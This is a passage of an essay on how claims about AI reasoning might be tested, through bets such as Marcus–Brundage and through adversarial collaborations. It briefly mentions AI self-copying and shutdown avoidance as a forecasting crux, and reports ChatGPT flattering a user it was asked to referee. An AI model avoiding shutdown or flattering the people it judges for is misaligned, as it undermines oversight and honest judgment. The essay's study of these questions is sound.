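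Some proponents have named results that would refute their views. Rothschild, for example, said what would prove him wrong about the importance of language. Skeptics who name a task haven't necessarily agreed to change their minds if a machine does it. Bender kept her view after machines met her examples, and LeCun moved on to new examples. Of the skeptics here, only Marcus bet money on his tasks before anyone had done them.

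### When a failure is blamed on the test

A proponent can say that a model failed only because the tester used a bad prompt or the wrong settings. This elicitation defense is sometimes correct. In 2020, two years before Hofstadter's essay, Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, gave GPT-3 a few examples in which the reply to a nonsense question was "yo be real". GPT-3 could then often tell nonsense questions from sensible ones. It could therefore recognize nonsense better than Hofstadter's questions revealed, though its need for the examples is also informative.

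Psychologists have had the same argument about infants. Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months don't look for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later researchers suspected that the babies forgot about the toy or couldn't coordinate the search. They tested this suspicion with tasks that required no searching, such as measuring whether babies look longer at events that would be impossible if the hidden object were still there.

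Proponents who use the elicitation defense also need to say what was wrong with the test, correct it, and accept the new result. OpenAI did most of this in the dispute over its ARC-AGI-3 settings. Proponents can say "a better prompt might have worked" after any failure, so saying only that does not commit them to accepting any result.

Even a specific defense makes a failed test weaker evidence against reasoning. Suppose a model that reasons fails half the time because of a bad setup, and a model that uses shortcuts passes 5% of the time. An observer who starts at even odds that a model reasons should lower that probability only to 34% after one failure. Now suppose the opponents agree in advance on five setups, and the results are independent. If the model fails in all five, the probability falls to 4%, because a model that reasons would do so only about 3% of the time.

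The extra attempts also raise the chance that a model using shortcuts passes at least once, from 5% to 23%. At least one pass in five attempts therefore raises the probability of reasoning to 81%, compared with 91% for a pass on a single attempt. With unlimited attempts, either kind of model would eventually pass, so a pass would not help tell them apart. A proponent who wants more attempts has to accept that a pass is weaker evidence and agree to a limit beforehand.

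Skeptics can similarly defend their position by saying that any success might come from an unknown shortcut. They, too, should name the shortcut they suspect and propose a test that would expose it.

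## Bets signed by both sides

A bet forces opponents to settle such arguments before the result comes in. They have to agree on a threshold, a date and usually a judge, and each loses something if wrong. Many offers never lead to an agreement. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars against Musk's forecasts of superhuman AI and got no reply.

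A bet also requires two people who expect different results. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander that he and Ernest Davis could find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in a day with GPT-4. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many. Few proposed bets have been so directly about reasoning, but it would have been a poor test because a day of determined questioning would turn up mistakes in most people's reasoning too.

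A bet's wording is another hazard, because someone can predict the outcome correctly and still lose on a technicality. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains the slang term for such a person, "rulescuck".

### Chess, conversation and the Olympiad

In 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He bet against several AI researchers, starting with John McCarthy and Donald Michie, and the total stake grew to £1,250. He won the bet in 1978 with a match victory over Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, though he lost one game. The terms left little to dispute because the rules of chess decide who has won. But the bet covered only ten years, and in 1989 Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, beat Levy 4–0.

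In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000, to go to charity. Their version of the test is much more demanding than the five-minute one that GPT-4.5 passed. Each of three judges interviews one machine and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine must fool at least two of the judges and get a median rank for humanness at least as good as two of the three people get.

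A judge has time to test reasoning in two hours, though the rules don't require it. Kapor thought judges would detect a machine because it lacked a human body and human experiences. If a machine passed, he would have to give up that argument, but he could still deny that it reasoned. The bet is open, and *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a page on the forecasting site Manifold, shows that users in early 2025 gave a 63% chance that an AI would pass this version by the end of 2029.

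In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI would advance gradually or in sudden jumps, and they looked for an event to which they would assign different odds. Christiano recorded an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky recorded at least 16%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Google DeepMind's July 2025 score as meeting that mark.

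Yudkowsky had considered an AI winning gold twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, they should have favored Christiano, but only by 92 to 84. Both men had thought gold unlikely, and neither had said that a medal would show reasoning.

### Seven milestones by 2026

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated. They listed seven events:

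1. An AI scores over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.
2. An AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
3. An AI solves over 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, counting only its first answer to each.
4. An AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.
5. A company trains one model with more than 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion.
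6. A robot washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed.
7. Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They bet that no more than one of these would happen, at even odds by January 2026 or at 3:1 in their favor by January 2030. Two people accepted. Tomás B. put up $500 against $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against $500 on the later one.

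Someone who stakes *a* to win *b* breaks even if the chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Tomás B. needed at least a 50% chance of winning to break even, and Helm-Burger needed 75%. One reader pointed out that the writer of the original post had claimed only 30%, so he could refuse both bets without contradicting himself. Barnett replied that the events fell well short of dangerous AI, and that anyone who expected such an AI soon should think these events much more likely. This is a fair answer, but it shows how hard it is to find a bet that tests exactly what someone said.

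Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, both long before the deadline. They would probably have lost anyway, because models passed 90% on MATH and won Olympiad gold before January 2026. A strict judge might have hesitated to count the MATH result, because the terms excluded any model that had trained on the test problems, and outsiders can rarely check that.

The ban on calculators was meant to ensure that the test measured reasoning. Dan Hendrycks, who created MATH, had explained that a competitor who can run code does not need to work out how to "succinctly reason to the conclusion". But the test grades only final answers. When a Google model's score jumped in mid-2022, Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many were simple exercises. He concluded mainly that he had overestimated the test's difficulty, rather than underestimated language models.

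He had some evidence for this, although it looks like goalpost-moving. Ordinary calculation software could solve some of the problems, and the previous record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, so the jump was less dramatic than it seemed. But he had relied on other people's descriptions and read the problems only after a model did well on them. Another reader said the result showed how much existing models could already do, and offered to bet on something else in place of MATH. Barnett declined because he knew of no better set of problems. He later commented on Manifold that he expected to lose because "my AI timelines were simply too long" and because he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones.

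### An economist's exams and a raven with a key

By January 2023 Barnett was betting on the other side. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had given ChatGPT one of his midterms and graded its answers a D. He bet Barnett $500 at even odds that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by the end of January 2029.

Within about two months, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. The questions and answers had been on Caplan's blog by then, so he sensibly controlled for contamination by trying a newer exam, and GPT-4 got an A on that too. Caplan's questions ask students to explain their answers, which makes them a better test of reasoning than multiple choice, though a student who has learned the standard arguments can also do well. The bet required A's on five of six exams, so one or two did not settle it, but by early 2025 Manifold's users gave Caplan only a 7% chance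 of winning.

Alexander made his bet in June 2022 with a reader called Vitor, who doubted that image generators would soon learn to combine the parts of a scene correctly. They agreed on five prompts, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. In June 2025 the best model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if at least three prompts each produced at least one image with every detail right. The writer Gwern would judge any dispute.

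The prompts were well chosen, because a model that had learned only which things tend to appear together might wrongly put the key in the woman's hand. But ten tries make the bet easier to win than it sounds. If a model gets a scene right only one time in five, it has an 89% chance of at least one correct image in ten, and a 99% chance of succeeding on at least three of the five prompts. The terms therefore showed what a model could do at its best, but were a weak test of how reliably it combined the parts.

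In September 2022 Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had already won the bet for him. Readers objected that some details in the images were wrong, and a company that evaluates AI output agreed. He withdrew the announcement, and in 2025 he won with images from a newer OpenAI model. The early dispute did no lasting harm because the terms said "every particular" and he accepted an outside opinion on what that meant.

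### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The most elaborate of these bets is dated December 30, 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage set out ten tasks adapted from Marcus's earlier lists. Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, expected rapid progress. He wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Both men agreed that this would be strong evidence of generality, the G in AGI. They left out physical tasks such as cooking so that the result wouldn't depend on robotics.

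The two sides will choose a panel of judges together. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They may count a task as achieved even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as building one would be feasible at modest cost. The suggested limit is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

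Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged him correct and thought AI had perhaps passed the reading task. On September 2, 2026, Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero". Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave an 85% chance that AI would complete the legal-brief task by the end of 2027.

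| Task | Best evidence in December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new movie, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers | No test to this standard | Open |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Taylor thought AI had perhaps passed in 2025 | Probably close |
| Write obituaries and short biographies of New York Times quality, with nothing made up | Marcus says models still make things up | Not shown |
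| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the private ARC-AGI-3 games | Met for small grid games only |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Ren and Khoja's forecast of 85% by the end of 2027 | Not shown |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | AI has written much longer Lean proofs, but a proof is not an ordinary program | Not shown |
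| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, almost unaided | None | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, almost unaided | Ren and Khoja gave 70% to a studio-quality script by early 2028 | Not shown |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries, almost unaided | OpenAI's October results in mathematics, most from a single prompt | Disputable |
| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | AI-written Lean proofs of major theorems | Probably close, but the agreed test is strict |

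Marcus made his count of "approximately zero" before GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC games, OpenAI's October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The count now looks too low if partial credit is included, but the bet doesn't allow partial credit, and Brundage loses even if AI does seven tasks perfectly.

The discovery task may cause the most argument. The Riemann proof is the most famous candidate, but Alpöge guided Claude for months, and the task allows little or no human involvement. The Clay Mathematics Institute has a similar problem with its million-dollar prize. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that the institute's rules predate AI and that the institute has not decided who should get the money.

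OpenAI's October results needed much less guidance, but the judges would have to decide whether any of them shifts a paradigm. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counted 372 papers and expected mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with the ideas "if and when" they understood them. The mathematician Akhil Mathew had made a related complaint in July about a result Alpöge obtained with Claude on the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial equations. He told Fortune (2026) that one could check it was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Judges who waited for mathematicians to understand the results might have to wait past 2027.

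The two men first wrote the proof-checking task to cover arbitrary proofs from the literature, but it has since changed. After Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, raised concerns, he and Davis, who had framed the task, discussed an easier version. It covers only proofs whose definitions and cited theorems are already in formal libraries, or can be traced to them by reading a limited number of further pages. The page limit has not been set. The AI has to succeed on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. If it had a 95% chance on each paper, it would pass 36% of the time, and even at 99% it would fail almost one time in five.

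### What the odds reveal

Brundage puts up $20,000 and Marcus $2,000. If *p* is the probability that AI does at least eight tasks, Brundage's expected gain in dollars is

2,000*p* − 20,000(1 − *p*),

which is zero when *p* = 10/11, or about 91%. If he took the bet on its financial merits, he thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning. Marcus gains on average whenever *p* is below 91%. He would have been right to accept even if he had expected to lose four times out of five, so his signature reveals very little about what he believes. The terms themselves warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

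Both men also pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the winner only chooses the charity for both sums. Suppose each would have given the same amount to his own charity without the bet, and Brundage thinks a dollar for Marcus's charity does 90% as much good as a dollar for his own. Losing would then cost him the equivalent of $2,000, and winning would gain him $200. The ratio is still ten to one, so the break-even point stays at 91%, but he has much less at stake than $20,000 suggests, and the harm to his reputation may matter more than the money.

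A figure of 91% is very high for these tasks. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two, so AI has to produce at least one of a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten noticed. Suppose AI has a 50% chance at each of these three tasks and a 95% chance at each of the other seven. If the tasks are independent, AI has a 74% chance of doing eight or more. To get to 91%, each of the three would need a chance of about 73%. The tasks aren't independent, since a model that can write a great book can probably also write a good screenplay, but it is hard to reach Brundage's figure without being confident about at least one of the three.

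In January 2025, the 54 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. That forecast is old, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that even people with the best forecasting records had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger gives a different impression, because only one of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026 came true. But it tracks the most prominent predictions, such as Musk's, so its results reflect those more than forecasting in general.

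### Reasoning or only performance

All these bets are settled by output. The MATH problems, Caplan's exams, the image prompts and the proof-checking task come closest to testing reasoning, because shortcuts are less likely to work on them. A machine can win the chess match or pass the Turing test by means other than reasoning, as Deep Blue and the slang-using version of GPT-4.5 showed. Dishwashing, driving and the size of a training run have little to do with reasoning in the ordinary sense.

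Even a bet on a hard task tests only skepticism about what AI can do. If Brundage won, Marcus would have to accept that AI was far more general than he had expected, but he could keep his view of how it works. At a conference in 2026, he said that AI companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods (Antithesis, *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, 2026). The bet allows systems of any design, so he could credit a winning system's success to its symbolic parts. He has also argued that success on easily checked mathematics is no evidence of success elsewhere. The ten tasks do test that claim, because they include work that can't be checked automatically, such as a novel or an obituary.

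A process skeptic could also bet, for example on how often a model's answer will change correctly when a tester edits one of its written steps, but none of the signed bets has terms like that.

### What losing changed

Litt has explained his change of mind more fully than any other bettor. In March 2025 he bet Besiroglu that by 2030 no AI would write a number theory paper, on its own, as good as those published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025. Besiroglu, who had bet against rapid progress three years earlier, staked $250 against Litt's $750. The AI could use up to $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt was to judge the quality.

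Other people also trust Litt's judgment, so making him the judge of his own bet is more reasonable than it looks. Ren and Khoja name him to judge their forecast about *Annals*-quality papers, and two X users have a $1,000 bet that depends on whether he says, at the end of 2030, that AI has produced any interesting mathematics.

At these odds, Litt would break even on average if such a paper had a 25% chance of appearing. A year later, New Scientist's *Mathematics is undergoing the biggest change in its history* (2026) reports, he wrote "I now expect to lose this bet". He conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced ten new results, though he said the bet's condition had not yet been met. This was generous, because similar claims have proved hard to settle. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes one such case. Its writer had predicted that AI would not get a paper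 into a top mathematics journal that year. In the summer she decided she had clearly been wrong, but on closer inspection she found the case more ambiguous.

In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt says he had expected models to do mathematics more as humans do. He had thought that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now says is definitely not true. He thinks models still lack many skills that people use but compensate with superhuman abilities elsewhere, and that some skills he had thought essential "weren't necessary".

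Litt is describing a mistake about what the test measured. He had treated a top-quality paper as evidence of the full range of a mathematician's abilities, much as Hofstadter once treated winning at chess as evidence of general intelligence. He lost on capability but formed a more definite view of process, that models reach some of the same results with a different mix of skills. A process skeptic could agree with much of that, and so could a proponent, since working differently from people doesn't mean working without reasoning.

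Barnett moved his median estimate for when AI would radically transform human life from about 2070 to 2047. He said his basic picture had not changed, and that he still saw a large gap between doing well on tests and transforming the economy.

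## Adversarial collaboration as a way to settle the question

Bettors only have to wait for an outcome, but none of the signed bets covers how a model reaches its answers. Finding that out takes an experiment, and opponents are more likely to trust one they designed together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named this method adversarial collaboration around 2000, though a few researchers had tried it earlier. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) lists a 1988 study by the two sides of a dispute about goal setting.

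### The method and its rules

Kahneman thought that scientific controversy, with its angry articles and replies, was "a waste of effort". *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* breaks his alternative into four steps:

1. The opponents work out exactly where they disagree.
2. They agree on what evidence would resolve the disagreement.
3. They gather that evidence together.
4. They publish the results jointly, whichever side the results support.

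Kahneman added that some projects need an arbiter to lead the work and collect the data.

The behavioral scientist Cory Clark leads the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The project also requires everyone to agree that the study could come out either way, and to name a result that would make them change their view at least slightly (Berger, 2022, *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off*). Clark calls these the "conditions of falsifiability".

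One of the project's studies tested whether people judge information by its quality or by whether they want to believe it. People were just as sensitive to quality when they disliked a claim as when they didn't care about it, but they rated unwelcome information lower overall. Clark said both sides were a little right and a little wrong.

Tetlock told Berger that the ideal adversarial collaboration has a powerful authority who can press both sides to be reasonable, whereas Clark has to rely on persuasion. Tetlock also doubts that the method can help people who "reserve the right to move the goalposts of proof whenever convenient".

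### What participants say about it

Isch and colleagues heard from 29 people who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favored the other side, and five people complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough. The researchers knew of no project in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat.

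This may be because the results were seldom one-sided. An arbiter of several projects said that nobody had entirely changed their mind, but that no result so far had warranted it. Or people may defend their theories even under these rules. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. It also probably makes the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project. Clark and Tetlock promote the method, so their modest account of its record is fairly credible.

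Almost all the participants said they would do it again, and most thought the study was better than their other work. They recommended choosing an arbiter whom both sides trust, writing an agreement that serves "almost as a contract", and including junior researchers with less invested in either theory. One arbiter hid from herself which experimental condition was which until she had analyzed the data. Isch and colleagues suggest that a less prominent supporter of a theory could take part if its main defender refuses.

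*Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), a harsher blog post from Replication Index, says that adversarial collaborations are rare and often conclude only that more research is needed.

### Two theories of consciousness

The best-known adversarial collaboration tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in this. In Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself, and it is located mainly toward the back of the brain.

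Both men signed the plan, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* before anyone announced results. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers who favored neither theory recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull. They tuned their analysis of the scanner and sensor data on a third of the participants and used the rest for the actual test.

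| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | Result | Integrated information theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about the picture? | The front shows both what kind of thing it is and which way it faces | Kind yes, direction mostly no | The back shows it, and the front adds nothing | As predicted |
| What happens while the picture stays up? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Only the first burst | Activity at the back that lasts as long as the picture | Found at a small share of sites |
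| Which areas become synchronized? | The front and the areas that recognize faces or objects, briefly | Not on the agreed measure | Areas within the back, throughout | Not found |

The missing second burst was the most serious problem for the workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes at the front showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis. The same analysis found the pattern in visual areas, so the method could detect it. The most serious problem for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchronization at the back, though the researchers had few electrodes in one of the relevant areas.

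Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict. The neutral researchers described the problems for each theory, and each theory's defenders then added their own interpretation. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed, and the workspace theory's supporters have since published their own interpretation of the data.

The quarrel had already worsened in September 2023, three months after the first results, when a group of critics posted a letter against integrated information theory. They argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims, The New York Times (2025) reports. IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng (2025) argued in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, published in *Nature Neuroscience*, that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the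 letter "had much fervor and little fact".

The critics were right that the experiment tested only part of the theory. Nobody can yet measure integrated information directly in a human brain, so the opponents tested predictions about where and when the brain should be active. If such a prediction fails, a theorist can change the predicted location and keep the rest of the theory. The neuroscientist Anil Seth writes in Nautilus that this compromise was necessary to make the theories comparable at all. He also reports Kahneman's view that a collaboration can succeed without changing the opponents' minds, because other people may change theirs.

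The clearest concession came from the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who in 1998 had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that within 25 years science would find the basis of consciousness in the brain. Koch conceded at the event where the team presented its first results, and gave Chalmers the wine they had wagered. He called the collaboration "a victory for science", but Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reported that other researchers were divided about it.

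A second round is under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on mice and nonhuman primates. Its co-authors include Tononi and Lionel Naccache, a colleague of Dehaene, so at least some of the opponents still think the method is worthwhile.

A test of reasoning could have the same weakness. "Approximate retrieval" is a broad idea, and the one about disguised puzzles is only one of the predictions that might follow from it. If that prediction fails, Kambhampati could drop it and keep the idea, unless he has said beforehand how much of the idea depends on it.

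### Forecasters and worried experts

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on a dispute for which no experiment was available. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and 11 who were skeptical. The worried participants were experts in the field. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events.

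The participants read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these changes often had little to do with the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

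The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried person whose estimate starts at 25% and who thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. The average, weighted by those chances, is still 25%. So there is an 80% chance that her estimate will rise by less than five points, moving further from the skeptics' estimates.

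One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. They also agreed about much of the future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

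Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of this to the two groups' general outlooks. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants gave such arguments more weight and thought about how often the arrival of a more intelligent species has wiped out less intelligent ones.

The dispute about reasoning is easier to test because the models already exist, so nobody has to wait until 2100. But some of its participants also rely on long theoretical arguments that their opponents distrust, and 80 hours of discussion may do little to change that distrust.

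### Language models as assistants

A more successful case concerned a much narrower question. People who glance at a display of faces tend to overestimate the share that belong to a minority, an effect psychologists call minority salience. Two groups of researchers disagreed about whether the overestimate grows when the minority in the display is also a minority where the viewer lives.

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* describes how language models helped Mellers, Yuan and colleagues in 2026. The models extracted each side's claims from the published debate, organized them to show where the sides disagreed, and drafted possible experiments. The researchers then turned the drafts into two preregistered experiments. They varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities, which let them separate the effect of a face being rare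 on the screen from that of it being rare in daily life.

People overestimated the minority's share, and did so more when the faces also belonged to a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two groups differed less in how confident they were about the main hypotheses. This was probably easier than in the consciousness study because the experiments directly measured what was in dispute. How much the language models helped is unknown, because Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their project with one run without them.

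Other researchers have tried replacing the human opponents with AI agents. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026), the agents defend rival theories of human cognition, propose experiments and register predictions. The first trials used data simulated from a known theory, so it was possible to check whether the process picked that theory. This could be a good way to find informative experiments, but an agent's concession doesn't bind the theory's human defenders.

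Using AI as a referee is riskier. A Replication Index blogger asked ChatGPT to judge his dispute with a statistician, and it scored the dispute five goals to four in his favor. He praised its neutrality, but it had also told him "you won" and advised him, as a coach might, not to reply again.

A language model could still sort out the two sides' claims in a test of machine reasoning. It should be a different model from the one being tested, and it should never have access to the final puzzles.

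### What comes closest for machine reasoning

Nobody seems to have run an adversarial collaboration on whether AI systems reason or understand, though there is certainly enough disagreement for one. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) cites a survey of 480 people in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

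The two sides in the dispute over letter-string analogies tested each other's objections, but they did so in separate papers, and neither had said beforehand what would change its mind. Dehaene and Naccache's exchange with Anthropic's researchers came closer to an adversarial collaboration, but it was about consciousness rather than reasoning.

The most substantial joint statement by opponents is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. Three of its authors had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon transforms the world. Two others, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had argued that AI's effects will be gradual, like those of electricity. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. At a workshop that July, some of them had spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the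 next few years and were surprised to find none.

All five thought that AI might match the best people on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including all three versions of ARC. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 therefore favored neither side. The two sides disagreed about what such scores mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think that these benchmarks are poor measures of the work they are supposed to represent, while *AI 2027* treats some of them as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

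The five said they were working on measurements that would show which of their two futures was coming. Narayanan and Kapoor have since started CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks and examines the results closely. But the author list in Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) includes nobody from *AI 2027*.

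The debate over machine reasoning has opponents who can state each other's views and experiments that could distinguish between those views. No neutral team has full access to a leading model, and neither side has promised in writing what it would concede.

### An illustrative protocol

The protocol below is an illustration that nobody has agreed to, and its numbers are invented. The parties are a proponent, a capability skeptic who says current AI can't plan under unfamiliar rules, and a process skeptic who says models plan by retrieving similar solutions.

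1. **The model is fixed first.** The developer gives a neutral team a digital fingerprint of the model, which would change if anyone altered the model. Only then does the neutral team write the program that generates the puzzles.
2. **The puzzles are disguised.** There are 400 block-stacking problems with random strings in place of the usual words. Each has one extra rule, such as a limit on the number of stacks, so that the standard method often fails.
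3. **The conditions are equal and limited.** The model gets one attempt at each puzzle and 100,000 tokens, with no code or internet access. The proponent writes the prompt after trying it on practice puzzles, and the skeptics check that it doesn't contain a method of solution.
4. **People do the same puzzles.** Two hundred adults attempt ten each, with paper and a time limit, so five people try every puzzle.
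5. **A program that only retrieves does them too.** The process skeptic builds a program that finds the most similar problem in a large library of solved ones and adapts its solution. Its score is an agreed estimate of how often a shortcut works.
6. **The neutral team edits one step.** It replaces a move in the model's chain of thought and lets the model continue.

A small example without the extra rule shows how the edit works. Block C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The shortest plan is to put C on the table, B on C, and then A on B. In disguise, A, B and C might become "zuk", "mip" and "tor", and "C is on A" might become "tor vorps zuk".

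Suppose the model has written that it will put C on the table. The neutral team edits this move to put C on B instead, and updates the position to match. The new move is legal but unhelpful. The old plan's next move, B onto C, is now impossible because C is on top of B. A model that works from what it has written will first take C off again, while one that had settled on its plan earlier and is only writing it out will try the impossible move. The edited text contains no false statement, so the model has no mistake to correct, and the rules don't allow it to erase moves already written.

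The team makes the edit before the text contains a complete plan. It counts only positions that the model can solve as new puzzles, so that a failure after the edit doesn't just mean the position was too hard.

| Party | Prediction for the model's puzzle score | Prediction for correct continuations after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent | At least 90% of people's score | At least 80% |
| Capability skeptic | At most half of people's score | None |
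| Process skeptic | Within 15 points of the retrieval program's score | At most 40% |

Each party also signs its concessions. If the proponent's prediction about the score comes true, the capability skeptic will concede that current AI can plan under unfamiliar rules about as well as ordinary people. If the model also beats the retrieval program by more than 15 points and continues correctly after at least 80% of edits, the process skeptic will concede that the kind of retrieval the program uses doesn't explain these plans, and that the written steps helped produce them.

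The proponent promises that if the model gets at most half of people's score, he will say that it can't plan as people do once the rules are unfamiliar. He also promises to stop citing its chain of thought as evidence of how it plans if it continues correctly after at most 40% of edits. If the results fall between the thresholds, nobody has to concede anything, but the parties still publish them together.

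Suppose people solve 80% of the puzzles, the retrieval program 20% and the model 74%. The proponent's threshold is 90% of 80%, or 72%, so the model's score is above it. But with 400 puzzles, the model's true rate could easily be anywhere from 70% to 78%. The parties therefore need to decide in advance whether the measured score is enough or the whole range has to be above the threshold. If the score is enough, the capability skeptic concedes.

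Suppose 240 of the 296 puzzles the model solved provide a usable edit. If the model continues correctly after 199 of these edits (83%), the process skeptic also concedes. If it continues correctly after only 84 (35%), the proponent can no longer use the chain of thought as evidence, but the capability skeptic's concession still stands.

### Who could sign, and what they would still dispute

The capability skeptic could sign the protocol, lose, and still object that stacking puzzles have exact rules and a definite goal. Marcus's main doubts are about open-ended work that has no automatic check, which this protocol wouldn't test. He would have to raise this objection before the results are in, and a second study could use such tasks with human judges.

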